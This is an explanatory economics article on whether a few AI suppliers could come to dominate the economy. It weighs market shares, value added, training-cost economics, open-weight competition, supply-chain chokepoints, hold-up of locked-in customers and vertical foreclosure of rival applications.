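# Whether AI Will Concentrate the Economy in a Few Companies, and What Might Prevent It

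## What it would mean for AI to concentrate the economy

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains once, at high cost, and then adapts to many uses. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. AI suppliers are the companies that develop these models and sell access to them or to products built on them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One model can draft a contract, write software and answer a customer's complaint, so an AI supplier can sell into far more industries than an ordinary software company. Some economists have therefore asked how much economic activity might take place inside a few of these firms.

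Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, describe the most extreme case. If a model could do any cognitive task a person can, and physical work too given the hardware, "the market for foundation models would be the entire economy". They call the scenario speculative but still want policymakers to prepare for it. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes as a tail risk an "AI black hole" that pulls in energy, logistics and much else. The economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, see a financial bubble in the same companies.

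### Three claims that sound alike

People disagree partly because they conflate three claims: that a few firms could dominate the market for AI, that AI could account for a large share of GDP, and that a few firms could control economic activity they don't own because other businesses depend on them. Any one of these could be true while the other two are false.

Market concentration is the share of a market's sales held by its largest firms. It is already high in AI, though how high depends on how the market is defined. Anthropic and OpenAI take 89% of revenue among AI start-ups, a group that excludes Google, according to The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*. Their share of the whole generative AI market is smaller, at over half. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts their combined revenue at about $105 billion a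 year in August, in a market approaching $200 billion. These shares alone don't show that AI is concentrating the economy, because a firm can dominate a small market without having any hold on the economy as a whole.

Comparing a firm with an economy requires value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. The value added of all firms sums to GDP, but their sales sum to more because the same dollar is counted again each time it passes from one company to the next. Revenue also depends on bookkeeping, which differs between the two leading AI suppliers. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains that when a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The two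 could add the same value and report quite different revenue. For OpenAI, the choice of method moved the annual figure from $50 billion to $70 billion.

Headlines often ignore the difference between sales, stock market value and value added. *Just how big is $6 trillion?* (Jassem, 2026) compares the revenue that AI companies will need by 2031 with the GDP of individual countries, and only the United States and China come out larger. This gives a feel for the scale, but it compares sales with value added. Stock market valuations are even less comparable to GDP. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November at $1.5 trillion, but that figure is what investors think all the company's future profits are worth today, not a year's output.

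### Who keeps the money

The AI industry has four layers. Chip companies design and make the processors; Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan does much of the manufacturing. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft run data centres full of those chips. AI suppliers train models and run them on that hardware. Application companies use the models to build products for particular jobs. A firm that owns several layers is vertically integrated. Google, for example, has its own chips, data centres and models.

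Most of what customers pay for generative AI passes through model developers to the operators of data centres. DeLong's *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows* relays estimates by the research group Exponential View for the first quarter of 2026. Of the $30 billion customers spent, application companies kept about $2.5 billion, model developers kept about $5 billion, and data centre operators received the other $22.5 billion. In the same quarter, Nvidia took in $81.6 billion for chips, which buyers bought mostly as a bet on future demand, and chip designers together paid TSMC $22 billion. DeLong warns that many payments inside the industry are "very funny money", so these figures are rough. Still, if model developers keep only about one dollar in six, their sales greatly overstate their place in the economy.

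A group of firms' share of the economy is roughly the product of three numbers: their share of spending on AI, AI's share of the economy, and the fraction of each dollar they keep as value added. Suppose four firms take 80% of AI spending and own every layer, so they keep the whole dollar. If AI is 2% of the economy, they hold 0.80 × 0.02, or 1.6% of it. If AI is 30%, they hold 24%, even though their share of the AI market is the same. The table adds a middle case and a version in which the four firms own only the model layer and keep one dollar in six.

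| AI's share of the economy | Four firms' share, owning every layer | Four firms' share, owning only the models |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 0.27% |
| 10% | 8% | 1.3% |
| 30% | 24% | 4% |

AI could also reach 30% of the economy without its largest firms holding much of it. If the four largest had only a tenth of the AI market, they would have 3% of the economy.

The bottom row of the table requires an AI sector that makes up 30% of GDP. The whole US digital economy made up 10.0% in 2022, according to Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026). That figure comes from a "satellite account", which US statisticians use to measure activity that spans many industries.

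The table does not measure control. A hospital might spend 1% of its budget on a model that runs its scheduling, records and billing. The national accounts would attribute at most that 1% to the AI supplier, but if the supplier cut the hospital off with no replacement at hand, much of the work funded by the other 99% would stop too. Carvalho worries that an AI company could harm firms it disfavours, or whole countries, by denying them access in this way. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports a small example, in which OpenAI decided to stop supplying its models to the coding tool Cursor and then reversed the decision. OpenAI was falling further behind Anthropic among business customers at the time, which suggests, though one case can't prove it, that a supplier with a close rival has less freedom to cut people off.

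### What AI does at work, and what people pay for it

Most of the AI use that researchers can observe is in office tasks. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note for the US Federal Reserve, points to software development, technical writing and analysis. Larger firms adopt AI more often than small ones, but use tends to be shallow even where many firms report it. In a four-country survey of nearly 6,000 executives between November 2025 and January 2026, 69% of businesses reported using AI, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Yet *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that most US firms use it lightly or not at all. The samples differ, and a firm may report using AI when only one employee uses a chatbot. The paper also finds only small effects so far on overall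 employment and productivity, with some sign of an effect on people early in their careers.

AI models' abilities have grown faster than firms' use of them. The data behind *The AI Buildout and the Economy* show that GPT-4, released in March 2023, could complete half of the software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, succeeded at the same rate on tasks that take a person about an hour. In mid-2026, Soto and her co-authors reported that this task length was still doubling every several months.

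Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, which Huxiu puts at 1.7 times OpenAI's. Their combined revenue was therefore roughly $27 billion, or $108 billion a year at that rate. That is under 0.4% of a US economy of $30 trillion, the figure Axios (2026) uses, and some of the revenue comes from abroad. The whole generative AI market, at close to $200 billion a year, is about 0.2% of a world economy of $100 trillion. Korinek and Vipra put the same market at $3 billion in 2023.

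One can also measure what the industry produces, including what it has not yet sold. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that US spending on computing for AI rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025. It assumes that about half of that computing goes into research and training, and counts this as investment, much as national accounts treat other research and development. *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, also by Korinek and McKelvey, reports that US "AI GDP" measured this way was about $250 billion in 2025, a little over 0.8% of a $30 trillion economy. That is larger than the revenue share but still some way below the table's top row.

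Growth could change this quickly. You and Bye calculate that if the leading suppliers' revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the present world economy in about six years. They rightly call this "very naive". Landymore, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI ended November at $50 billion in annualised revenue, flat over two months and a fifth below what the company had hoped for. Two flat months at one company are weak evidence of an industry slowdown, particularly if some of its customers went to Anthropic.

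The investment plans are a better yardstick. Bernstein and Cummings compare several independent estimates and find that the companies building data centres need an extra $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion a year in AI revenue by 2030 to justify their spending. That is 2% to 3% of a $100 trillion world economy, measured in sales rather than value added. So even the spending that Bernstein and Cummings consider a bubble would pay off in an outcome near the top row of the table. The bottom row describes an outcome about ten times larger.

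### The argument in five premises

To get from today's industry to an economy that a few companies hold, the concentration argument needs roughly the following.

1. AI can do a large part of paid work.
2. Only a few firms can supply it.
3. Those firms keep the gains instead of passing them on in lower prices.
4. Economic activity moves into those firms, or into a few large users of AI.
5. What AI cannot do or own is too small or too weak to matter.

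The premise about paid work has the most momentum. Its best-known difficulty is what Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls weak links, essential tasks that limit output however abundant everything else becomes. Desktop users today have 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to compute. Jones thinks AI may well speed up growth, but only once it has automated the vast majority of weak links.

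Carollo and his co-authors find that a handful of companies dominate model development in the United States. The strongest version of the premise treats AI as a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more. Open-weight models are evidence against this, because their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone with enough computing power can run them. In the spring of 2026, fewer than 6% of American consumers who used AI used an open-weight model, though these models were quickly becoming more popular on platforms that serve heavy users.

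How much of the gains an AI supplier keeps depends on competition. Suppose an insurer pays its claims staff $10 million a year, and an AI supplier can do the same work at a cost of $1 million. If the insurer has no alternative, the supplier can charge $9.5 million and keep nearly all the saving. If several suppliers compete, the price may fall towards $1 million, and the saving goes to the insurer. If rival insurers can buy the same AI, they will cut their premiums, and policyholders will eventually get most of the saving. In all three cases the insurer pays less in wages. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work, could therefore fall a long way without any concentration among firms, with the income going to the owners of thousands of companies or to landlords.

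AI suppliers currently keep very little of the value they create. Bernstein and Cummings estimate that in 2025 Anthropic lost $1.76 and OpenAI lost $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. Meanwhile, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 US consumers were getting $172 billion a year in consumer surplus from generative AI, meaning value to them beyond what they paid. The winners of the race for customers may still be able to raise prices later, but this premise is a prediction, with no current profits to support it.

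Activity then has to move, and in the insurer's case some of it does so automatically, because money that used to pay staff counted in the insurer's value added and now counts in the AI supplier's. How much moves depends on the price of AI, and a falling price can shrink an input's share of spending even as people use far more of it. In Korinek and McKelvey's figures, AI output, adjusted for quality, grew more than twentyfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while spending on AI computing grew about 2.4-fold.

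The last premise covers the rest of the economy. This includes construction, utilities, transport and hospitality, which Soto and her co-authors class as having low exposure to AI, as well as land, personal care, and the governments that write the rules. If this remainder is large and people spend on it what they save elsewhere, AI suppliers can dominate their own market while holding only a modest share of GDP.

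The three claims depend on the five premises to different degrees. Dominance of the AI market requires only the premise about supply. A quarter of GDP in four firms requires all five, or nearly so. Control through dependence requires that AI do important work and that customers have few alternatives. It doesn't require the premise about prices, because a company that sells at cost can still choose its customers. The economy could also become concentrated in companies that don't supply AI. If good models were free to everyone, the largest retailers, banks and manufacturers might still gain the most from them, since they have the data, customers and capital. Carvalho's "black hole" is concentration through the AI suppliers, and Carvalho makes it conditional on how hard and expensive it is for a newcomer to catch up with the leading models.

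## Whether only a few companies can supply advanced AI

Training a leading AI model costs a great deal, but serving one more customer costs little. Korinek and Vipra argue from this that the market for foundation models could narrow to a few firms, or even one. A developer pays a large fixed sum to train the general model, a smaller fixed sum to adapt it to each kind of work, and a computing cost each time somebody uses it. The training bill is the same for a thousand customers or a billion, so the company with the most customers can charge the least and still cover it.

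Because one model can do many kinds of work, developers also benefit from economies of scope. A developer that has already paid for a model can enter another line of work for little more than the cost of adapting it, while a company that trains a model for a single product has to recover the whole training cost from that product.

New companies also struggle to get the computing, data and researchers they need. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing used to train leading models grew about fourfold a year for 15 years, and spending on it about threefold. If spending kept growing at that rate, a single model could cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. Established technology companies hold emails, videos and social media posts that others can't train on. Researchers like to work where they have plenty of computing and strong colleagues, so a new company has to pay them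 more to leave established ones.

Developers can also train on their customers' conversations, which might widen a leader's advantage. Korinek and Vipra think this matters less than it did for search engines or social networks, because conversations aren't the main source of improvement. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that if each extra batch of data helps less than the one before, companies that are behind can gain more from new data than the leader. ChatGPT users also benefit little when other people sign up, unlike users of a social network. The argument that only a few companies can supply advanced AI therefore rests mainly on cost.

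### How much a second supplier costs

A firm's average cost per unit is its fixed cost divided by the number of units it sells, plus the cost of serving one more unit. If the fixed cost is $10 billion and each unit costs $1 to serve, a firm that sells 1 billion units has an average cost of $11, and a firm that sells 10 billion has an average cost of $2. At a price of $3, the larger firm would make a profit, while the smaller one would lose $8 on every unit.

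Under this formula every market is technically a natural monopoly, because a second firm has to pay F again. How much that matters depends on the size of the market.

| Units sold in the whole market | Average cost with one firm | Average cost with two equal firms | Extra cost of having two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $11.00 | $21.00 | 91% |
| 10 billion | $2.00 | $3.00 | 50% |
| 100 billion | $1.10 | $1.20 | 9% |

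In a large enough market, customers would barely notice the waste, and competition could easily save them more than ten cents a unit.

Suppliers survive only if customers pay enough above c to cover F. Suppose customers buy 10 billion units, competition leaves a margin of $2 on each, and F is $10 billion. The total margin of $20 billion can then support two firms. If the market triples, it can support six, but if F also triples, it can still support only two. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether training costs or expected profits will grow faster. So far the two have roughly kept pace. Training spending about tripled each year in the data Korinek and Vipra cite, and You and Bye's projection started with leading suppliers' revenue also tripling each year. If both trends continued, the number of firms the market can support would stay about the same.

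Running costs also weaken the case for a single supplier. An AI agent, a model that carries out a long task on its own, can use many times more computing than a chatbot answering a question. Suppose serving a unit costs $10 instead of $1. In the 10-billion-unit market, the average cost is then $11 with one firm and $12 with two, so the extra cost of having a second firm falls from 50% to 9%. Korinek and McKelvey assume that about half of US AI computing goes to serving customers. If so, today's industry is some way from the textbook case in which nearly all the cost comes up front.

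### Models that age in weeks

The formula assumes that a company pays F once, but *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) shows that developers have to keep paying it. The study followed 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send work to almost any company's models. The typical leading version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. A trained model doesn't wear out, so the loss came from newer models. About four fifths of the lost share went to rival companies' new versions, and price competition accounted for almost none of the loss.

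Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and $1 per unit to produce. If it stays competitive for a year and sells 10 billion units, its average cost is $2 per unit. If it stays competitive for only three months and sells 2.5 billion, its average cost is $5. When models become outdated quickly, it is therefore more expensive to remain a supplier, which could reduce the number of companies that try. But it is also harder for any of them to stay ahead, because last year's spending does little to help them compete with this year's models.

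Market growth has offset much of the revenue that leading versions lose as their share falls. OpenRouter's revenue rose about twelvefold over a typical leading version's first year, so a version still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than at the start, despite its much smaller share. If the market stopped growing, a version's revenue would fall as steeply as its share. The figures also come from the customers who can switch most easily, since a developer on OpenRouter can change models by editing one line of text. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies with tested systems to move more slowly. Even on OpenRouter, the rate of decline depends on the type of work. A leading model's share of programming use halves in nine weeks, while its share of translation use doesn't decline.

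A developer's knowledge stays valuable longer than the models it sells. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer carries into its next versions loses roughly 40% to 50% of its value a year. At that rate, a company could stay among the leaders for years while each of its products lasted months.

### More developers and lower prices

The number of language model developers has risen about fivefold since early 2024, whereas it should be falling if fixed costs were shutting companies out. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a June 2026 policy brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts 9 developers in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number of their models in use rose from 22 to 453.

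The OECD's researchers also scored models with a weighted index of standard tests and found the cheapest one available at each level of quality. They call these models the AI Economic Frontier. In three years the number of developers on it rose from two to eight, and models typically stayed on it for only a few months. A quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or roughly half each year.

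This is good evidence of competition, but a company can reach the frontier by selling the cheapest mediocre model, so the eight developers on it could not necessarily all build the best one. The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic and acknowledges that data on market shares are hard to get. Its index also measures the price per token, the small unit of text by which developers bill, while customers care about the price of a finished task. If an agent uses many more tokens than a chatbot did, the customer's bill can rise while the index falls.

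Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found a much larger fall when they held quality fixed, with the price of models as good as the best of 2023 dropping about a thousandfold. Yet the average price customers paid per token hardly changed, because they kept moving to better models. Competition has made old capabilities almost free, but developers can still charge for new ones until rivals catch up.

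The lead on OpenRouter changed often in 2025, with Anthropic, Google and xAI each having the largest share of traffic at some point. The ten most popular models at the end of the year had held only 20% of the market four months earlier, and none of them existed ten months earlier. However, most of the new companies develop open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues counted 75 developers of open models and only 10 of closed ones, and the number of closed developers hadn't changed since April 2025.

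The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a common measure of concentration, adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal firms score 2,500. US competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the index for AI model services fell from 4,558 to 2,086, and concludes that the market is correcting itself and that regulators have less reason to hurry. This seems premature, since 2,086 is still above the agencies' threshold and is equivalent to about five equal firms.

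### Open-weight models and the cost of switching

Open-weight models change the cost formula most directly, because a company that hosts one doesn't pay to train it. F almost disappears, and the host competes on running costs. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. Fourteen open models each had at least ten hosts. At the same level of test performance, open models cost about 90% less than closed ones.

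Open models stayed below 30% of tokens in 2025 in Demirer and colleagues' data. One explanation for this limited use is that tests of the models miss qualities that customers care about. Another is that customers care little about price. Across the models on OpenRouter, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, according to *State of AI* (2026). Customers there tended to use closed models for valuable work and open models for low-value, high-volume work.

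Companies also tend to settle on one model. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one in a given month rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to about half in mid-2025, but most of those firms still sent over 90% of their work to a single model. They interpret the use of other models as experimentation. Firms can still replace their main model a few months later, and the turnover on OpenRouter suggests that many do, so relying on one model isn't the same as being locked in. Switching may get harder as agents build up stored instructions and memory with one supplier, and *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how this can happen even as token prices fall.

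On OpenRouter, use had shifted substantially toward open models by mid-2026. Closed models handled about 80% of tokens between May and September 2025. In July 2026, the closed models of the four leading US developers handled only 23%, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), although their total use was still rising. Chinese open-weight models alone accounted for about 66% of activity that month. The same study cites an estimate that open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance in 2025, at a price of $0.23 per million tokens, compared with $1.86 for closed models.

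The market is much more concentrated by revenue than by token traffic. If 2025 prices still held and everyone else's tokens sold at the open-model price, the four US developers' 23% of tokens would bring in about 70% of the spending. In the wider generative AI market, Anthropic has roughly 34% and OpenAI roughly 20%, based on third-quarter revenue. Even without Google, those two shares contribute more than 1,500 points to the concentration index, which puts the market close to the threshold that US agencies use.

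An open model can hold prices down even when few people use it, because customers can threaten to switch. Since early 2025, other Chinese suppliers' prices have reportedly followed those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, even for customers who never switched. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* also links each major open release to price cuts by closed rivals. This pressure on prices depends on companies continuing to pay for training and then give the models away. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could afford to do so with its Llama models because it earns its money from advertising, and that as a latecomer it had little chance of selling a weaker model. A company that caught up with the leaders would have less reason to release its models openly.

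### Chips, cloud and minerals

Entry is much harder further up the supply chain. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the same index to compare the layers of the industry, from the models to the metals in the chips. The last column of the table gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce each score.

| Layer | Largest shares | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
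|---|---|---|---|
| Model use on OpenRouter | 19% (top firm) | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |
| Gallium | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1 |

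One firm supplies about 86% of AI processors. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged beside an AI processor. The Dutch company ASML makes all of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits.

Copper mining interrupts the rise, scoring only 1,206, about the same as model use. The table also switches from counting companies in the upper rows to counting countries in the gallium row. Counted by country, the model layer scores about 5,500, since nearly all leading developers are American or Chinese. So Akimitsu's gradient partly reflects the choice of what to count, though it still holds among the chip-making steps, where every row counts companies.

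How much a supplier can raise its customers' costs depends on its input's share of those costs. If an input makes up a fraction θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ%. Gallium is a tiny fraction of a chip's cost, so even doubling its price would barely make the chip more expensive. But a chip maker that can't get any gallium can't make the chip. China required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. The danger is that a supplier can cut off customers who depend on it, and its share of GDP doesn't measure that control.

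Companies and governments could undo some of this concentration. Gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Building the equipment to recover it would take money and years, but would not require a new mine. Concentration in processors would be harder to undo, though Amazon and Microsoft have been following Google in designing their own.

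The companies with the most control over the supply of advanced AI may not be the ones the concentration argument is about. They include Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which mostly sell to other businesses in the same industry. An AI supplier that buys its chips from a near-monopolist and rents its data centres from one of three large cloud companies is in a weak position to keep the gains. That fits DeLong's figures, in which most of customers' spending ends up with data centre operators.

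### What the spending could leave behind

The cloud companies are building on a scale that few others could attempt. The OECD brief puts capital spending by the five largest US technology firms at $400 billion in 2025 and cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. West (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee in June that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent $130.65 billion in the first quarter, 71% more than a year earlier. Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, for a total of as much as $740 billion.

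A new AI supplier doesn't have to match this, because it can rent computing power. Korinek and Vipra point out that Elon Musk's xAI had one of the three highest-rated models within 17 months of its founding. But renting means depending on companies that also sell their own models. Electricity is another constraint. A new US generator typically waits about five years for a grid connection, which favours companies that already have one.

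The spending might also turn out to be too high. *After the AI Crash* (2026) deals with the financial crisis that over-investment could cause. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash could increase concentration, even though the companies at its centre would lose the most money. The dominant firms could absorb their weakened rivals, as happened after the railway busts, unless regulators act first.

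Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, explains why the result could be worse this time. Railway tracks and fibre-optic cables lasted for decades, so other businesses could keep using them after the original investors lost their money. But Kshirsagar puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years. If a bust came in 2027, a bankrupt data centre full of two-year-old chips would be worth little to a new competitor, and only companies with a large and steady flow of cash (Kshirsagar names Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta) could keep buying new ones.

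The AI industry has already consolidated somewhat. In 2024 Microsoft paid $650 million to license technology from the start-up Inflection AI and hired its co-founders and most of its staff. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think that rising training costs helped drive these deals. Because none of them was a formal takeover, they are harder for competition authorities to stop.

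Two things could weaken Kshirsagar's argument. Owners of AI chips write them off over five or six years, and if the chips do stay useful that long, a bust would put useful equipment on sale cheaply. An older chip that is too slow to train a leading model might still run an open-weight one at a profit. The surviving companies may also be financially weaker than they look. West cites a Morgan Stanley projection that the big technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and generate only half of that in cash. Kshirsagar adds that open-weight models might remain useful after an AI bust. Anyone with a copy could keep using it after its developer fails, though nobody would be paying to train its successor.

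### If AI speeds up AI research

Korinek and Vipra describe one more route to monopoly. Developers use their own models to write code and do research, so a company with a better model can build the next one sooner. If further progress doesn't get harder too quickly, the leader pulls further ahead with each generation. In the extreme case, a model improves itself without human help and the other companies never catch up. When Korinek and Vipra wrote in 2024, AI was producing just over a quarter of new code at Google. By September 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions, according to Infobae's report on the company's securities filing.

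Whether a lead grows depends on how much faster the leader works and how much the followers can copy. If the leader is six months ahead and the followers close 40% of the gap each year by hiring its staff, reading its papers and studying its products, they gain 2.4 months a year. The leader then has to progress 20% faster than they do on their own to keep its lead. With a lead of two years, the followers would gain 9.6 months a year, and the leader would have to be 80% faster. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader's speed advantage from better tools grows at least as quickly as the amount there is to copy.

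The evidence so far suggests that followers can keep up with the leading developer. In Demirer and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each remained the best available model for about a year. From April 2024 the top position changed hands more often, and each new leader improved on the last by less, even though developers were using AI more in their own work. Followers can also buy access to the leader's public models and use them for research. Even when AI writes the code, developers need chips to test new ideas, and the leader has to buy them from the same few manufacturers as everyone else.

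That record is weaker evidence for a world in which AI does most of the research. There, the leader's advantage comes from the gap between the model it uses internally and the one it sells, and it can widen that gap by holding its best model back. The OECD already lists selective access to the most capable models among the risks to competition. A developer that withheld its best model for a year could do research 20% faster than its rivals, or much faster than that. Economists tracking prices and market shares would have no early sign of this lead, because they see only the models on sale.

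## How AI suppliers could take over their customers' business

An AI supplier can earn money from its lead most simply by selling access to its model. It can also compete with its customers, buy them, or raise prices once they can't manage without it. Carvalho's "AI black hole" scenario combines all of these. It would require suppliers both to keep most of the gains from AI and to absorb other companies' activity.

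### State backing, cheap capital and acquisitions

Carvalho argues that governments have strong reasons to remove whatever slows AI down, because the United States wants to stay ahead of China and rich countries need growth to pay for pensions and healthcare. Carvalho expects governments to exempt AI companies from rules on land use, energy, copyright and data protection, then help finance them, and then guard their models from theft. Governments this involved might also prefer a few strong companies to many weak ones, because competition reduces the profits that pay for research and can push companies to take risks with safety.

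Government backing would lower the favoured companies' cost of capital, so they could outbid others for land, energy, chip makers and the firms that turn models into products. The owners of those firms would have reason to sell, because a business inside the favoured sector would face lighter rules and get state-provided security. Firms that stay independent face hold-up, because once a firm has cut its staff and rebuilt its operations around a model, the supplier can raise the price and take much of the profit. Carvalho thinks accounting, clerical work, customer support, marketing and consulting are at immediate risk, and that physical industries will follow if robots improve.

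The evidence for the government's part is mixed. Carvalho cites Stargate, a $500 billion data centre venture led by OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and Microsoft, as a sign of the state picking winners. The companies announced it at the White House, but that wasn't a subsidy. By August 2026 the US government was also adding restrictions. 龙, in *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, cites a report in The Information that the Trump administration had pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to release some new models in stages, with each customer needing approval for access. This is heavier regulation than Carvalho predicted, though it might still protect the leaders if newcomers find it harder to comply.

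Cheap capital has arrived, mostly from private investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's October prospectus as showing $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand. Anthropic has not used this money to buy its supply chain. It has promised to spend about $800 billion on computing, and it owes at least $269 billion of that to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. Those three companies also resell Anthropic's models. An AI supplier with such large commitments to its computing providers is itself exposed to hold-up. Google fits Carvalho's description better because it is already vertically integrated.

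### What a locked-in customer stands to lose

Suppose a firm saves $10 million a year by using AI, before paying for it. A competitive price for the AI would be $2 million a year. The firm has dismantled its old way of working, and switching to any alternative, whether another supplier's model or rehired staff, would cost it a one-time $6 million. The supplier now sets a price for the next three years.

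If there is no other supplier, the firm can only go back to its old methods. It would lose $30 million of savings and pay the $6 million as well, so it will accept any price up to $36 million, which is more than the AI saves it. An ordinary monopolist can't charge a customer more than the product is worth, because the customer can decline to buy. With hold-up, the customer has already adopted the AI, and it can end up worse off than if it never had.

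Now suppose a second supplier offers an equally good model for $2 million a year. Over three years, the firm would pay $6 million in fees and $6 million in switching costs to move, so its present supplier can charge at most $12 million for the same period. That is $6 million above the competitive price, equal to the switching cost, however much the AI saves. If the firm has kept its instructions, records and tests in a form that works with any model, and can move for $1 million, its present supplier can charge at most $1 million above the competitive price.

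| The firm's alternative | Most the supplier can charge over three years | Excess over the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| No other supplier | $36 million | $30 million |
| A weaker model that saves $9 million a year, $6 million to switch | $15 million | $9 million |
| An equal model, $6 million to switch | $12 million | $6 million |
| An equal model, $1 million to switch | $7 million | $1 million |

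Most customers of a leading AI supplier today could probably switch to a slightly weaker model. Goldstein and Salib argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) that other developers can match a leading model about six months later at a fraction of the cost. That limits how much worse the alternative can be, but it doesn't lower the cost of switching. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that switching costs last longer than technical leads. It puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to twelve months, whereas Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is deeply integrated into customers' testing and compliance systems.

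Competition between suppliers can also make up for some of what customers lose through lock-in. A supplier that expects to collect an extra $6 million later can afford to offer up to $6 million in discounts to win the contract. If its rivals do the same, the discount offsets the later price increase. This fails if the suppliers collude, which Carvalho thinks would be easy if the government limited their number and exempted them from parts of antitrust law. It also fails if customers don't expect the price to rise and so don't bargain for the discount.

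A long contract at a fixed price would protect customers from price increases, but many of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026). They can cut their spending whenever they like, but they presumably have no guarantee of future prices.

Anthropic has told investors to expect much higher margins. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* cites internal projections in which gross margin, the share of sales left after the cost of serving customers, rises from about 50% to 77% by 2028. Customers would then pay about $4.35 for every dollar it costs to serve them, up from $2. Anthropic could reach 77% by raising prices or by cutting costs without passing on the savings. Either way, its rivals would have to refrain from undercutting it.

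### When it pays to handicap a rival

An AI supplier that sells its own applications can also harm competing ones without raising prices, by giving them slower responses, tighter usage limits or fewer features. Economists call it vertical foreclosure when a company uses its control of an input to shut rivals out of the market for the finished product.

Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models a single supplier that sells access to many identical application developers and also runs an application of its own. Customers choose among the applications by price and quality. An application's quality is a weighted average of the model service it receives and the developer's own effort. The supplier first sets the price of access and the quality of service that it and its rivals get. Developers then decide whether to enter the market and how hard to work. In this model, giving rivals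 worse service pays when

α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × r × η ÷ q

The left side is the gain from attracting customers to the supplier's own application, where α is the weight of model service in an application's quality, m is the supplier's profit margin on its application, S is that application's market share, and s is each rival's share. The right side is the access revenue the supplier loses when rivals leave the market. It depends on the access price p, the probability r that a rival is in the market, the sensitivity η of that probability to service quality, and the quality q that rivals receive. The temptation is therefore strongest when the supplier earns a lot on its own application and little from selling access, and its rivals cannot switch to another supplier.

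Suppose a supplier makes $40 a month on each subscriber to its own programming tool, and $10 a month on each subscriber to a rival tool that runs on its model. If it slows the rival tool down and 100 subscribers leave, it loses $1,000 a month. It gains $1,200 if 30 of them move to its own tool, but only $800 if 20 do because the rest choose tools that run on another company's model.

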